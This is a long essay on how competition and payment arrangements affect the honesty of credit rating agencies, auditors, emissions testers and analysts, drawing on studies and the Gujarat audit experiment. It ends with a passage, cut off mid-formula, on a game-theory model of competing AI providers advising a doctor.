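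They also used an instrument, a variable that predicts Fitch's share but should have no other connection with ratings. For each industry, they drew a straight line from Fitch's share in 1995 to about 35%, the median share in 2006. Fitch's predicted share would rise by about 2.5 percentage points a year in an industry where it started at 8%, but by only half a point where it started at 30%. A boom in an industry in 2002 could not affect Fitch's predicted share there.

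With the instrument, the estimated effect on ratings was two to 15 times as large as before, depending on the other adjustments. One of the four estimates was not statistically significant. Becker and Milbourn sensibly advised against inferring much about the size of the effect. So large a change suggests that the instrument reflected something besides competition, perhaps because ratings were rising for other reasons in industries where Fitch started small. Becker and Milbourn used the instrument only to test whether ratings rose, so it doesn't support the results on yields and defaults.

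Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The link disappeared once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries, and they concluded that competition had not inflated corporate ratings. Becker and Milbourn had controlled for permanent differences between industries, but an industry can also change in ways that affect both its ratings and its demand for a third agency.

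This criticism refutes the claim that Fitch's growth substantially inflated corporate ratings. Ratings may still have become less informative, because an agency can become less accurate without becoming more generous. Neither study shows any sign that competition from Fitch made S&P and Moody's better at rating companies. In a later review, *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?*, Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017) called the effect of competition on corporate ratings an open question.

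The effect may be small partly because S&P and Moody's rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. A company that dislikes its S&P rating can refuse to pay for it but usually can't stop investors from seeing it.

### Evidence from Japan and Canada

In 2007, under the 2006 Act, the SEC registered the Japan Credit Rating Agency, a local competitor of S&P and Moody's. Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, found that the two global agencies then lost market share in Japan, and that their ratings of Japanese companies rose compared with their ratings of companies elsewhere in the region. The SEC's decision followed from an American law and had nothing to do with how risky Japanese companies were, so this is better evidence than Fitch's growth that competition causes ratings to rise.

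HKUST's summary *Market power and credit ratings globally and Japan* (2023) describes ratings as "more inflated" when the agencies lose market power. That assumes the earlier ratings were right. Hung and colleagues also found that between 1994 and 2016, after adjusting for companies' finances, S&P's ratings became about 2.6 notches harsher for American companies and 4.3 notches harsher for those in other rich countries, though defaults did not become more common. Companies with unexpectedly low ratings went on to borrow less, so excessive strictness also does harm. Competition in Japan may have made the ratings too generous or corrected some of that harshness.

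In Canada, the smaller agency seems to have been the one that lowered its standards. *Does competition affect ratings quality?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2019) found that DBRS, then a small Canadian firm, gave more favourable and less informative ratings when it faced more competition from S&P. This fits DeAngelo's argument that small firms have less to lose.

### New agencies in structured finance

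The new entrants that Congress hoped for have had little success with ordinary company bonds. Sibthorpe counted 5,588 investment-grade bonds from American companies, excluding banks and utilities, at the end of 2024. S&P had rated 94% of them and Moody's almost 99%. Smaller agencies have done better in structured finance, where a bank can choose different agencies for each deal. By 2020, Kroll, which entered the market after the crisis, was rating about half of new American mortgage-backed securities, and DBRS about a third.

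Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, found that new rating agencies gave higher ratings than the established ones after the 2008 crisis. If the crisis had taught everyone to value strict ratings, the newcomers should have competed by being careful. The gap was largest for interest-only tranches, which receive part of the interest on the loans but none of the principal. Flynn and Ghent also found some evidence that the established agencies became more generous as the newcomers gained market share. They did so when their reputations were very poor and there was less fee income to win.

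Agencies later lowered some of these ratings. ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017) reports that DBRS changed its method and downgraded a series of interest-only securities, most of them less than three years old. They had been rated AAA, but a DBRS manager said the market had not been trading them as AAA securities. Kroll downgraded the riskier parts of a $1 billion deal from 2014. The banks had asked several agencies for preliminary opinions on those bonds and then hired only Kroll. National Mortgage News' *Ratings shopping never died in CMBS market now facing crisis* reports that the SEC later fined Kroll and Morningstar's rating agency over their work on securitized debt.

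The evidence from home-loan securities is more mixed. *Intensified competition and the impact on credit ratings in the RMBS market* (van Breemen, Fabozzi and Vink, 2022), a working paper published by the European Central Bank, covers 4,190 American and European tranches issued between 2017 and 2020. Moody's and DBRS agreed on 57% of the tranches they both rated. DBRS gave the higher rating on 24%, and Moody's on the remaining 19%.

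When Moody's gained market share, Kroll became more generous than Moody's, as one would expect of a small agency under pressure, but DBRS became stricter. When DBRS gained share, it gave higher ratings than Moody's. This could mean that competition makes some agencies stricter, but the same pattern would appear if banks gave more work to whichever agency was more generous at the time. Small agencies, especially Kroll, were also more lenient towards the largest issuers. We can't tell from this comparison which agency was right, because it covers differences between ratings and not later losses.

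The effect of a new rival can depend on which agency it is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS did.

### Rating a bond as an auction

Market shares are a crude measure of competition, because an agency cares about the competition for each deal. Cohen and Manuszak (2013), in *Ratings Competition in the CMBS Market*, estimated how likely Fitch was to be hired for each commercial mortgage deal between 2002 and 2007. Deals that Fitch was more likely to rate had less protection against losses.

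*Competition and Strategic Incentives in the Market for Credit Ratings* (Chu and Rysman, 2019) treats the choice of agency as an auction, an approach Chu set out in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation*. Each agency bids by giving the bank a preliminary figure for how much protection an AAA rating would require.

Economists who study auctions can often use a bid and the strength of the competition to infer what the bidder thinks a painting is worth. Chu and Rysman used the same method to infer how much protection the agencies really thought the bonds needed. They found that the agencies had substantially distorted their ratings in the banks' favour, and that the distortion shrank after the crisis.

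The researchers also used the model to simulate policies that regulators had been considering. A hypothetical example shows why the rules of the auction matter. An agency believes a deal needs $18 million of protection, and the fee for rating it is $500,000. Each $1 million the agency takes off its requirement raises its chance of being hired by 20 percentage points, which adds $100,000 in expected fees. If the expected damage to its reputation is $60,000 for the first million and $150,000 for the second, it will ask for $17 million.

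When another agency enters, each $1 million the first agency cuts from the amount it asks for raises its chance of being hired by 35 percentage points, which is worth $175,000 to it. It will therefore ask for only $16 million. But if the bank had to hire every agency, or could not choose among them, asking for less would win no extra work, and the agency would ask for $18 million however many competitors it had.

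This example leaves out one possible benefit of entry. A new agency might know something the others have missed, and its honest opinion would then be useful even if the bank paid for it.

### Competition among local auditors

Auditors compete partly in local markets, because companies usually hire a nearby office. A city where six firms share the work is more competitive than one where a single firm has most of it. Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013), in *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?*, compared American metropolitan areas and found that companies restated their accounts more often where the audit market was more competitive.

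Newton, Wilkins and two other colleagues then looked for opinion shopping, in which a company changes auditor, or keeps its present one, to get a more favorable opinion. They studied opinions on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Researchers can't see the opinion a company would have received from the auditor it didn't choose, so they estimate it from the opinions similar companies received. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (2016) found that companies succeeded in shopping for clean opinions, and did so more in competitive markets.

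Both results suggest that competition makes auditors more lenient. However, the most competitive markets tend to be in big cities, and companies there may differ from others in ways that are hard to adjust for. Restatements are also an imperfect measure of leniency, since a careful new auditor can cause one by finding an old mistake.

Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013) reached a partly different conclusion in *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?*, which covered 42 countries. The reported earnings of Big Four clients were of higher quality where the four firms together had a larger share of the market, but of lower quality where one or two of the four dominated the others. Higher quality meant, for example, that companies were quicker to admit losses.

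Suppose the Big Four do 80% of the audits in each of two countries. In the first, each firm has 20%. In the second, one firm has 50% and the other three have 10% each. Both countries depend equally on the Big Four, but companies in the second have less real choice among them. The usual measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, would be far higher in the second country. It would also be higher in a country where the Big Four had taken work from dozens of small firms, even if those four were competing hard.

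The studies agree that having many small audit firms does not guarantee quality, but they disagree about whether a dominant firm is a problem. Newton and colleagues found fewer restatements in American cities with concentrated audit markets, while the international study found lower-quality earnings where one of the Big Four was far ahead. Differences in law may explain some of this, since an American auditor with little local competition still has to worry about the SEC and private lawsuits. Together, the studies offer some support for having several large firms of similar size, but little for simply adding more firms.

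### Car inspectors and stock analysts

Car inspections are a simpler case than audits or ratings. In New York, cars must pass regular emissions tests, and drivers can choose which private garage does the testing. The state limits what garages can charge, so they can't compete much on price, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. This saves drivers the cost of repairs but exposes other people to more pollution.

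*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a good reason to be lenient. New garages seem to have used leniency to win business.

With so many tests, the pattern is very unlikely to be chance. It also shows that leniency doesn't require complicated products or huge fees. But nobody pays less for a car because a lenient garage tested it, so garages don't face the pressure from outside users that is supposed to keep auditors and rating agencies honest. We therefore can't use this case to judge how strong that pressure is.

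Stock analysts work for brokerage firms, and outside investors use their forecasts of companies' profits. These forecasts tend to be too optimistic, partly because the analysts' employers and the companies they cover like good news. *Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) examined mergers between brokerage firms. If both firms had an analyst covering the same company, the merged firm often let one of them go. The company therefore lost an analyst for reasons that had little to do with its prospects.

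When mergers reduced the number of analysts covering a company, the loss of competition made the remaining analysts less reliable. Over the next year, their forecasts became more optimistic relative to forecasts for similar companies. The effect was much stronger where few analysts had covered the company to begin with.

A company that wants flattering forecasts has to win over every analyst, or investors will notice the one who disagrees. If it has a 50% chance of winning over each analyst independently, it will win over all of them 25% of the time when there are two, but only about 3% of the time when there are five. Having more garages, by contrast, helps a customer, because he needs only one to say yes.

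### Why the results differ

The cases differ in who chooses the expert, how soon people discover mistakes, and whether those relying on one opinion can also see competing opinions.

| Expert | Who chooses? | When do mistakes show? | Can users see rival opinions? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tester | Driver | Rarely | No | More lenient |
| Agency rating mortgage bonds | Issuing bank | After years | Only those the bank publishes | Usually more lenient |
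| Agency rating company bonds | Issuer, though the two largest agencies rate nearly all bonds | After years | Mostly | Disputed |
| Auditor | Audited company | After years, if ever | No, there is usually one opinion | Disputed |
| Stock analyst | Investors choose whose forecasts to use | Within months | Usually | Less biased |

Becker and Milbourn suggest that analysts differ from rating agencies because institutional investors pay indirectly for analysts' work and because analysts make short-term predictions. A profit forecast is tested when the company next reports its results, so an analyst who is wrong every quarter soon has a poor record. A bond may not be due for 10 or 20 years, and the person who rated it may have retired by the time investors learn that the rating was too generous.

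These differences mostly occur together, so it is hard to say which matters most. Comparing company bonds with mortgage bonds helps only partly. Competition more clearly did harm in mortgage bonds, where a bank could keep an unwelcome opinion from investors, but those bonds were also harder to rate and came from a few powerful banks.

In at least one case, experts paid by their clients became stricter under competition. A.M. Best was the only agency rating American insurers' finances until S&P entered the market. The 2017 review by Bae and colleagues describes research by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, who found that S&P required a stronger insurer for the same grade. The insurers that sought a second rating were better than average for their A.M. Best grade and wanted to prove it, which a lenient agency's rating would not have done. Lizzeri's model of competing certifiers predicts this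 kind of result, which depends on buyers knowing that one agency's A indicates a stronger insurer than another's.

According to the same review, S&P's ratings became lower and more responsive to market measures of risk after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began rating the same companies. Competition from Fitch, which issuers pay, had produced no such improvement. If S&P was too strict, it could lose an issuer's fees to Fitch but not to Egan-Jones, which could still embarrass S&P by spotting trouble first.

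## Does changing who pays or appoints the expert help?

S&P's different responses to Egan-Jones and Fitch suggest that the source of an expert's fee may matter as much as the number of competitors. The best test comes from outside finance, in Gujarat, India, where a regulator let four economists change how factories got their pollution auditors.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required the factories most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, sample the waste water and chimney smoke, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict because they barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports.

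*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and factories all thought audit results were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors reportedly charged as little as 10,000. At those prices they can't have taken all the samples, so they must have made up some readings.

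In 2009 the researchers took all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half of them at random for a new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
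- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system. The table shows the results for dust from chimneys. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| Share of dust readings just under the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
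|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the dust limit, but the repeat checks showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings were false passes. The new system cut false passes by about 80%.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories that had not chosen it, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms.

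The factories responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest factories probably improved most because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations, so factories just over the limit risked little if an auditor reported their pollution honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% when a reading was only slightly too high.

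### Which part of the treatment worked?

The researchers introduced the changes together, and they had too few factories to test each one separately. They thought the changes depended on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a firm known for leniency would get more work, and occasional checks might not outweigh that incentive. If nobody checked, an auditor with an assigned client could keep the fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe. An auditor paid too little could not afford to take samples.

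There is some evidence about individual parts of the new system. When the accuracy bonuses began, the pollution that its auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But all of them became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at old-system factories, which still chose and paid them. If that tentative finding is right, repeat checks do some good even when the client pays.

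Gujarat's auditors invented data even though they already faced compulsory rotation and the threat of losing their licences, so these two popular remedies were not enough. The experiment doesn't establish that clients should not pay their auditors, because the checks might have caused most of the improvement.

Gujarat's auditors also did work that was unusually easy to check. A water sample has a correct reading, and a second team can find it within days. Parts of a financial audit are similar. If a second firm had asked Wirecard's supposed banks to confirm the missing €1.9 billion, it would probably have exposed the fraud quickly. But a second rating of a ten-year bond is only another opinion. Much of the cheating in Gujarat was also deliberate, so it is unclear how the new system would affect auditors who sincerely believe a client's doubtful figures.

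### Bond ratings when investors paid

Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared Moody's and S&P's grades for the same bonds. From 1970 to 1974, when only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's grades were lower. After S&P began charging issuers too, its grades rose and the difference disappeared.

The bonds probably had not simply become safer, because Moody's, the benchmark, would have noticed that too. S&P also raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greatest, on bonds that would bring in larger fees or that came from weaker borrowers. A general change in its methods would probably have affected other bonds too. The study is good evidence that charging issuers led to higher ratings. It is less clear that the ratings became worse, since S&P could have been too strict before. The study also covers only one change at one agency.

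Egan-Jones provided a second test when it began selling ratings to investors in the 1990s. In a 2014 article in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Han Xia compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones started covering it. After coverage began, S&P's ratings tracked risk more closely, and its rating changes gave investors more new information. Xia thought this was because S&P was worried about its reputation.

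S&P still charged issuers throughout, so an investor-paid competitor may improve issuer-paid ratings without the whole industry having to change. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover. If it picked companies its subscribers were worried about, S&P may have been watching them more closely anyway.

Strobl and Xia earlier compared issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings of the same companies. As Duflo and colleagues summarise it, the gap between the two ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This supports the view that fees partly caused the gap.

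### Investors who want high grades

Having investors pay should help only if investors want accurate ratings. American life insurers often have a reason to prefer high ones. State regulators require them to hold capital against each bond they own, but less if the bond has a higher rating, a part of the regulatory licence that survived the Dodd-Frank Act. According to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, an insurer with a $100 million bond rated BBB needs about $1.5 million of capital, less than half of what it would need if the bond were rated BB-plus. The insurer can distribute the capital it frees up to its owners or use it to grow.

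Insurers increasingly buy bonds with private letter ratings, which agencies disclose only to the issuer and selected investors. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate their rules, gives these ratings the same weight as public ones. Institutional Investor reports that life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds and loans grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios.

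Confidentiality is a legitimate reason for some of this growth. A family company that borrows from three insurers may not want its finances discussed in public. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) notes that the NAIC itself considers private ratings well suited to such lending, partly because they are confidential.

A change in the capital rules made it possible to test this explanation. Until 2021 the NAIC grouped ratings into six broad bands. Every bond from AAA down to A-minus carried the same capital charge of 0.39%, which encouraged insurers to buy the riskiest bonds in each band because they paid more interest. The new rules set a separate charge for nearly every rating notch. The capital required for a $100 million bond rose from $390,000 to $1.02 million if it was rated A-minus, and fell to $160,000 if it was rated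 AAA.

Insurers that had bought bonds near the bottom of each band lost the most from the change. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these insurers increased their use of private ratings more than other insurers did, especially if they were short of capital. A desire for confidentiality alone should not have produced this difference. These insurers bought more bonds with private ratings, including some that issuers had sold publicly, but not more privately sold bonds with public ratings. They therefore seem to have wanted the private ratings, not private lending in general.

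*Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Drexler and Polacek (2026), found a similar shift at large insurers as early as 2018. The NAIC had proposed the change the year before, so the insurers seem to have been preparing for it.

### How inflated are private ratings?

In a paper posted in 2026, Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School compared privately and publicly rated bonds with the same grade. The privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to lose so much value that insurers had to write them down, although fewer than 1% did. The researchers estimated that private ratings were two to three notches too high. By that estimate, a bond privately rated BBB is about as risky as one publicly rated BB-plus or BB, both of which are below investment grade. Agencies also downgraded the privately rated bonds less often.

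Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds that the same company had outstanding in the same quarter. The privately rated bond carried a capital charge about 1.9 percentage points lower than a similar publicly rated one, a saving of $1.9 million on a $100 million bond. Privately rated bonds also paid almost a percentage point more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. After the 2021 reform, the insurers it affected most appeared to make their portfolios safer. About half of that improvement disappears once the inflated private ratings are corrected.

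But a higher yield doesn't prove that a rating is inflated, because investors also want extra interest on bonds that are hard to sell, and ratings aren't supposed to measure that. Drexler and Polacek tried to separate these two causes of higher yields. Among the bonds that insurers bought between 2020 and 2025, those with private ratings yielded an extra 1.26 percentage points, after adjusting for grade and other features.

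Some of that was for default risk. Privately rated bonds were half a percentage point more likely to default than similar public ones, which is roughly the difference between BBB and BBB-minus over three years. Yields on public bonds with those two grades differed by 0.57 points. By this rough measure, extra default risk explains a little under half of the 1.26 points.

Privately rated bonds were also harder to sell. When insurers sold large amounts of them, the price fell much more than for publicly rated bonds. An insurer selling an entire issue had to offer the buyer about half a percentage point more in yield. One reason may be that the ratings are secret, since a buyer who can't read an analysis of a bond will pay less for it.

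The Chicago study may understate the default gap. It counted a bond as defaulted once its regulatory grade fell to the lowest category, but for a privately rated bond that grade normally comes from the private rating. An agency that was slow to downgrade would keep a failing bond out of the count.

Insurers do not seem to have been fooled by the ratings. Privately rated bonds were no more likely to default than other bonds with the same yield, so insurers had demanded enough interest to cover the risk. By contrast, buyers of AAA mortgage bonds in 2006 accepted low yields. Insurers collect the extra interest on privately rated bonds, but their policyholders are protected by less capital than the rules were meant to ensure.

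### The rating agencies' reply

Life insurers get most of their private ratings from three smaller agencies: Egan-Jones, Morningstar DBRS and Kroll (now KBRA). The three biggest agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised firms rose from about 2,000 to 7,000, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Institutional Investor. DeAngelo's theory predicts that small firms are more likely to give in to a client, because they have fewer other clients to lose.

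KBRA and Morningstar say they apply the same standards to public and private ratings. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), all of KBRA, pointed out in a reply to the Columbia paper that a write-down is an accounting decision and not a default. The paper counted a one-dollar write-down the same as one of several million dollars. Its data also did not identify which agency rated each bond, so the paper could not show that any particular agency was lenient.

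Their best objection is that the problem is small. The Columbia researchers estimated that insurers would need up to $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings were accurate. That estimate assumes every private rating was two notches too high, but the researchers' strongest evidence came from speculative-grade bonds, which KBRA puts at only about a tenth of the total. Even if the assumption is right, Cox and colleagues calculate that the shortfall is about half of one percent of the industry's capital. KBRA earns fees from these ratings, but the arithmetic is sound. Inflation of that size would not bankrupt the industry, though it could matter a great deal to the few insurers that have private ratings on more than half of their bonds.

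The Chicago study weakens KBRA's first objection, because it used a measure much closer to default and still found a gap. But it found the gap in a different place, among investment-grade bonds, where 0.43% of the privately rated ones defaulted each year compared with 0.09% of the publicly rated ones. Among speculative bonds there was almost no difference. These figures come from only 64 defaults of privately rated bonds, so it is still unclear which private ratings are the most inflated.

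The NAIC had earlier made a more direct comparison, using 109 securities that its own staff had graded and that later received private ratings. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the private ratings were higher by an average of 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 notches at large ones. Seventeen securities that the staff had graded as speculative received investment-grade private ratings. After the industry objected, the NAIC withdrew the study for more editing and had not reissued it by June 2026.

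The sample probably exaggerates the average gap, because an insurer that is happy with the staff's grade has little reason to get another. But seeking another grade only when unhappy with the first is also ratings shopping. The Columbia researchers found the same pattern in their larger sample, where a bond's grade rose more than four times as often as it fell when the bond moved from the NAIC's own staff to a private rating.

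### Who pays for a private rating?

Private ratings would be a striking failure of investor-pays if they were always disclosed only to the investor who pays for them, as Drexler and Polacek describe. But ProgramBusiness' *Regulators Seek Rating Details for Privately Issued Bonds Held by Insurers*, a trade-site article, says that companies usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds. KBRA discloses that it receives money from issuers, insurers, guarantors and underwriters of debt, as well as from website subscribers.

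The disclosure is the best evidence because KBRA knows who pays it, although it covers all of KBRA's ratings, not just private ones. The safest conclusion is that either side may pay, and none of these sources shows what share each side pays for. Private ratings are therefore not a clean test of the investor-pays model.

Changing who pays the rating agency may still not be enough. The borrower wants a high grade because it makes the bond easier to sell, and the insurer wants one because it can then hold less capital against the bond. An agency that refuses will disappoint both, whoever pays. Sometimes the two sides belong to the same group. Apollo and KKR, two of the largest private lenders, also own life insurers that use private ratings heavily.

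Critics say Egan-Jones itself has become part of the problem. Gschossmann and colleagues cite research by Bonsall and others that found its ratings more optimistic than other agencies'. They also cite a July 2025 letter to the firm in which Senator Elizabeth Warren referred to reports that about 20 analysts had graded more than 3,000 private investments. The firm's earlier record was with subscribers who wanted warnings about companies in trouble, so being strict then is consistent with being lenient now.

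The SEC has become warier of the firm too. In March the SEC (2026) refused to exempt Egan-Jones from a rule that forbids an agency to rate a bond for a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. In August it declined to let the firm register to rate asset-backed and government securities, having earlier questioned whether Egan-Jones had the money and managers to produce sound ratings, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). Egan-Jones (2026) replied that it expected to address any concerns, and its existing registrations, including the one for corporate bonds, were not affected.

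Insurance regulators are trying to check the ratings instead of changing who pays for them. In 2024 the NAIC gave its staff the power to challenge ratings they consider unreasonable. The power was due to take effect in January 2026, but KBRA (2026) reported in June that it had been delayed. The NAIC is also designing a way to vet the agencies themselves. In August a working group sent the proposal back for revision with help from PwC, according to draft minutes from the NAIC (2026).

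### Sarbanes-Oxley: a new employer for the auditor

After Enron, Congress changed who appoints auditors in the United States but not who pays them. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's audit committee, made up of directors independent of management, must hire the auditor, set its fee and supervise it. The Act also banned auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial systems, among other services, though they could still sell tax advice if the committee approved. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to have to change audit firms as well, but Congress did not require it.

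Having an audit committee appoint the auditor takes some power away from the finance director, whose figures the auditor is checking. But Enron had an audit committee of outside directors, led by an accounting professor, and it did not object to the practices that Andersen rated as high risk. Directors who own shares in a company and like its managers may not want a stricter auditor. The restatement study by Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz also gave little support to two of the consulting bans.

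The Act's biggest change was to replace the big firms' reviews of one another with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body under the SEC that can inspect and fine audit firms. The board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory levy, so an audit firm cannot switch to a more lenient inspector.

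PCAOB inspections resemble the repeat checks in Gujarat, but the colleges there took new samples, while PCAOB inspectors mostly read the auditor's files. They can see that an auditor failed to test a figure without knowing whether the figure was wrong. In 2023, auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits that the board reviewed. That share fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they are riskier, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

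KPMG cheated to improve its results in PCAOB inspections. It hired former PCAOB staff, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and reworked some of the files in advance. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC. The episode suggests that inspections put pressure on firms, but also that a firm can respond by improving its paperwork rather than its audits.

It is hard to say how much the Act improved audits. Congress introduced all its changes at once, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but unlike them, it did not keep half of the companies under the old rules for comparison. The Act also required managers to certify their accounts personally and lengthened prison sentences for fraud.

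American politicians have since become less sure they want a separate inspector. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its duties to the SEC, but the Senate left this out of the final law. The SEC's chairman then asked the board's head, Erica Williams, to resign, and she left in July. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman of the board and replaced most of its members.

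### Assigning rating agencies

Congress came close to making a more radical change for rating agencies. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker that would have stopped banks from choosing which agency first rated a structured bond. Banks would still have paid the fee, but a new board with an investor majority would have assigned an agency to each deal and could have given more work to agencies with better records.

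The final Dodd-Frank Act told the SEC to study the idea and to adopt it unless something else would work better. SEC staff published a report in December 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but the SEC never adopted the plan. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) blames regulators for frustrating the Act's reforms of the industry.

Assigning agencies would have removed the main reason for leniency, since an agency could not have won the job by asking for less protection. Banks could still have bought extra ratings from agencies of their choice, but investors would have had one rating from an agency the bank had not chosen.

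Opponents worried that an agency with guaranteed work would become careless, as critics of the regulatory licence say agencies did before 2008. Investors might also treat the assigned rating as government-approved. A board could discourage carelessness by rewarding accuracy, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but the accuracy of ratings takes much longer to measure. The Gujarat auditors' errors came to light in about two weeks, while a bond rating may take ten years to test. A board that could not wait would have to judge agencies by how closely they agreed with market prices or with one another. In 2006, that would have rewarded agencies for making the same mistake about house prices as everyone else.

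In 2008 the big rating agencies agreed with Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, to charge for their work up front instead of earning a fee only if the bank liked the result. In Bolton and colleagues' model, upfront fees remove an agency's reason to inflate a rating. In practice, a bank that has paid for a strict rating can still take its next deal to another agency.

### Ratings that nobody ordered

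The SEC did adopt a rule meant to help agencies that a bank had not hired. Those agencies could not easily rate a mortgage bond, because only the hired ones saw the details of the loans. Rule 17g-5, which took effect for these bonds in June 2010, required banks to post the information they gave to the hired agencies on a website that other registered agencies could use. An agency that had lost a deal for being too strict could now publish its own rating and warn investors.

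Agencies have published very few such ratings. They sometimes comment on deals they did not rate, which gives investors part of the benefit. But a full rating takes analysts' time, and the rule does not require anyone to pay for it. The agency would also be criticising a bank that might otherwise hire it for the next deal.

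## Would competing AI providers check one another?

Many people now ask AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about their health, money and work. Like investors reading a bond rating, they often can't judge the answer themselves. But several companies sell these systems, so someone who doubts one answer can ask a different company's system. The companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors to check that their systems are safe.

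Competition between AI providers and independent safety audits could fail for different reasons. Competing systems might correct each other's advice even if every safety auditor were too friendly with the client, and an auditor could be independent even if there were only one AI company to audit.

### Two drug companies and a doctor

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, used game theory to ask whether a user can get good advice from several AI systems when every provider's interests differ from hers. In their model, the user has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she doesn't know. The providers know more than she does, and each wants to influence her choice. Each provider commits in advance to a rule for how its system will answer, much as a company trains a model and then releases it. The user knows these rules. She questions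 the systems, works out what their answers imply, and acts.

One of their examples is a doctor who takes advice from AI systems that drug companies built or sponsor. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose drug A is right for 60% of patients and drug B for the other 40%, and the doctor can't tell which patients are which. The right drug is worth 10 points to a patient, and the wrong one is worth nothing. Each company values that benefit too, but gains an extra 6 points when the doctor prescribes its drug and loses 6 when she prescribes the other.

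The table shows the average result per patient.

| | Doctor prescribes A to everyone | Doctor prescribes the right drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6 | 10 |
| Maker of A | 12 | 11.2 |
| Maker of B | 0 | 8.8 |
| Average of the two companies | 6 | 10 |

If the maker of drug A has the only AI system, it does best by telling the doctor nothing useful, because she will then prescribe A to everyone. Once the maker of drug B enters, it gains by telling her the truth. It would gain even more by exaggerating how often B is the right drug, but then the maker of A would gain by correcting it. The market reaches equilibrium only when the doctor prescribes the right drug to every patient.

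Now suppose the maker of A sponsors both systems. Both providers get 12 points if the doctor learns nothing and 11.2 if she learns the truth, so neither has a reason to tell her. Adding eight more systems with the same sponsor would not change this, but adding one from the maker of B would.

### The condition and the guarantee

Competition worked in the first case because the companies' biases cancelled out, so the average of their interests matched the patients' interests exactly. Collina and colleagues require only that the user's interests lie close to some weighted mix of the providers' interests.

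Write *u* for the user's payoff and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ for the payoffs of the *k* providers. All of these depend on what the user does and on the facts. The condition requires weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that

|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

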